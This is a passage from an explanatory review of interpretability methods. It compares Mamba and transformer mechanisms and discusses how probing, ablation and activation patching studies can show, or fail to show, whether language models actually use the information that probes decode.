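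Mamba and the transformer thus follow a similar procedure using different components. On a second task, which had a hierarchical structure, Mamba without its convolutions learned a form of induction closer to attention. Otherwise, each architecture used the same mechanism on both tasks. This consistency makes the differences between architectures more convincing, although both tasks are synthetic and much simpler than ordinary language.

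*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and transformer circuits and a functional similarity of 0.23. The gap suggests that similar activations can accompany different functions, but scores on two different measures aren't directly comparable. Judging whether 0.23 is low would also require the same scores for two transformers trained from different seeds.

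Comparing whole representations also gives some evidence of agreement, as when Gabriel and colleagues compared text distances. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) makes a finer comparison by matching individual sparse autoencoder features between the two kinds of model. Matching features can show that both models represent the same concept, but the models could still compute it differently.

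### Decodable information that a model doesn't use

A network can contain readable information that has little effect on its answers. The pizza network is a clear example because researchers know how it works. Its embeddings contain six circles. The network was 99.7% accurate using only three of them, and 16.7% accurate using only the other three. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the second set formed early in training to handle pairs on opposite sides of the first circles, and that the network later stopped using it. A probe could still read a number's position from either set.

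Researchers have looked for the same gap in language models by comparing probe accuracy with behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) did this for grammar in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their main probe finds a linear projection in which the distances between words match their distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. Its score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. A model succeeds on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

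Models with better probe scores weren't reliably better at grammar. A ten-percentage-point increase in probe score was associated with a 1.3-point increase on BLiMP, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). For a different probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on, the slope was zero.

Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement, such as matching "herself" to "the girl", was significantly related to a syntax probe. Even this relationship may not reflect grammar, because a control probe that learned only similarities in word meaning, and nothing about sentence structure, was strongly related to irregular word forms, another phenomenon in the BLiMP grammar benchmark.

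The result does not rule out a moderate effect, since the 95% interval for the main slope runs from about −0.4 to 3.0 BLiMP points per ten points of probe score. The models' overall BLiMP scores were also close together, roughly 78% to 86%, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

For some of the hardest sentence types, Agarwal and colleagues checked sentence by sentence whether the probe found the one link that matters, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and whether the model chose the right sentence. The two results matched in only 40 to 60% of cases. If either the probe or the model succeeds half the time, unrelated results would match 50% of the time. So whether the probe finds the link does little to predict whether the model will choose the right sentence. The researchers didn't change any activations, so the models might still use grammatical information that this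 kind of probe doesn't capture.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested more directly whether models use the information that probes detect. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question would be wrong, in seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen families. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.583 to 0.726, and in five of the models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor. They then steered each model at six strengths, using the mean difference in activations between right and wrong answers. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

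Roy and colleagues offer two explanations: the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or they may have chosen the intervention badly. They changed one layer at one position, just before the answer began. A simpler possibility is that the models lacked the necessary knowledge. If a model has never learned who wrote a book, a general direction for correctness can't supply the author's name. The smallest models answered only 10 to 13% of the questions correctly, so missing knowledge was probably common. A probe could still be detecting a state that the model uses, for example to hedge or decline, even though changing that state can't produce the missing fact.

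### What ablation and patching can show

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove part of an activation and measure the effect on the output. To remove a direction w of length one, they replace the activation h with h − (w·h)w. If this changes the model's behaviour more than removing random directions does, the model depends on something along w.

Removing a probe's direction doesn't always remove the property the probe detects. In the earlier example of weights and patterns, a model stores s + t in one coordinate and t in the other, where s is truth and t is topic. Removing the best probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves s/2 + t in both coordinates, so truth is still partly readable. Removing the mean difference, which lies along the first coordinate, leaves only t and erases truth from that layer. Ablating the probe's direction could therefore have no effect on a model that does use truth.

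Liu's ablation of the overthinking direction lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ablating each of ten random directions changed it by an average of +0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The comparison is suggestive, but with only ten random directions, even a result worse than all of them would occur by chance one time in eleven.

Liu gives two possible reasons for the damage. The direction may overlap with computations the model needs for medical questions, or it may itself be necessary for correct reasoning. Liu also estimated the three mistake directions on half the data and removed them from the other half, but the probes' performance in classifying mistakes dropped by only 0.2 points. The ablation may therefore have harmed Llama's answers without removing what the probes detect.

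Activation patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another run instead of deleting it. In Jayabahu's game, a researcher could run a model on two prompts that differ only in the secret bit, then copy the activation at one layer and token from the first run into the second. If the answer changes to match the first prompt, the copied activation contains information that later layers can use. Patching a whole activation also uses values the model itself produced, whereas a large steering vector can push an activation outside its normal range.

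To test a single direction w, the researcher copies only the score along it, replacing h with h + (w·h′ − w·h)w, where h′ is the activation from the other run. This test can give a false positive. Suppose coordinate 1 encodes the property but has no effect on later layers, while coordinate 2 affects the output but is always zero in normal use. With w = (1, 1)/√2, h = (0, 0) and h′ = (2, 0), the patched activation is (1, 1). The output may change because coordinate 2 is now 1, even though the model never uses coordinate 1. Patching each coordinate separately would reveal the mistake.

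A failed intervention has more possible explanations. The model may store the property in several places, so that removing one copy makes no difference. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, token or strength, or a fixed direction may be too simple. In Liu's study, a small nonlinear network trained to move activations towards those of correct answers raised accuracy by 2.8 points where fixed directions had failed. Testing the intervention on a behaviour known to respond to it, such as refusal, can rule out faulty code but not these other explanations.

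Comparing mechanisms between models requires matching interventions in both. One such test uses a fitted map to transfer a steering vector from one model to another, though steering vectors usually transfer less well than probes. Even when two models respond identically to an intervention, they can compute the answer differently. For example, changing an input from 3 to 4 increases the answer by one in both clock and pizza networks, although they use different algorithms.

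An intervention partway through the computation could distinguish a clock network from a pizza network. Suppose a researcher rotates the intermediate point by 30 degrees on a 12-hour circle. In a clock network, the answer moves by one hour because the point's angle is already the answer. In a pizza network, it moves by two hours because the network has yet to double the angle. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that both published networks average their inputs, the answer should move by two hours in both.
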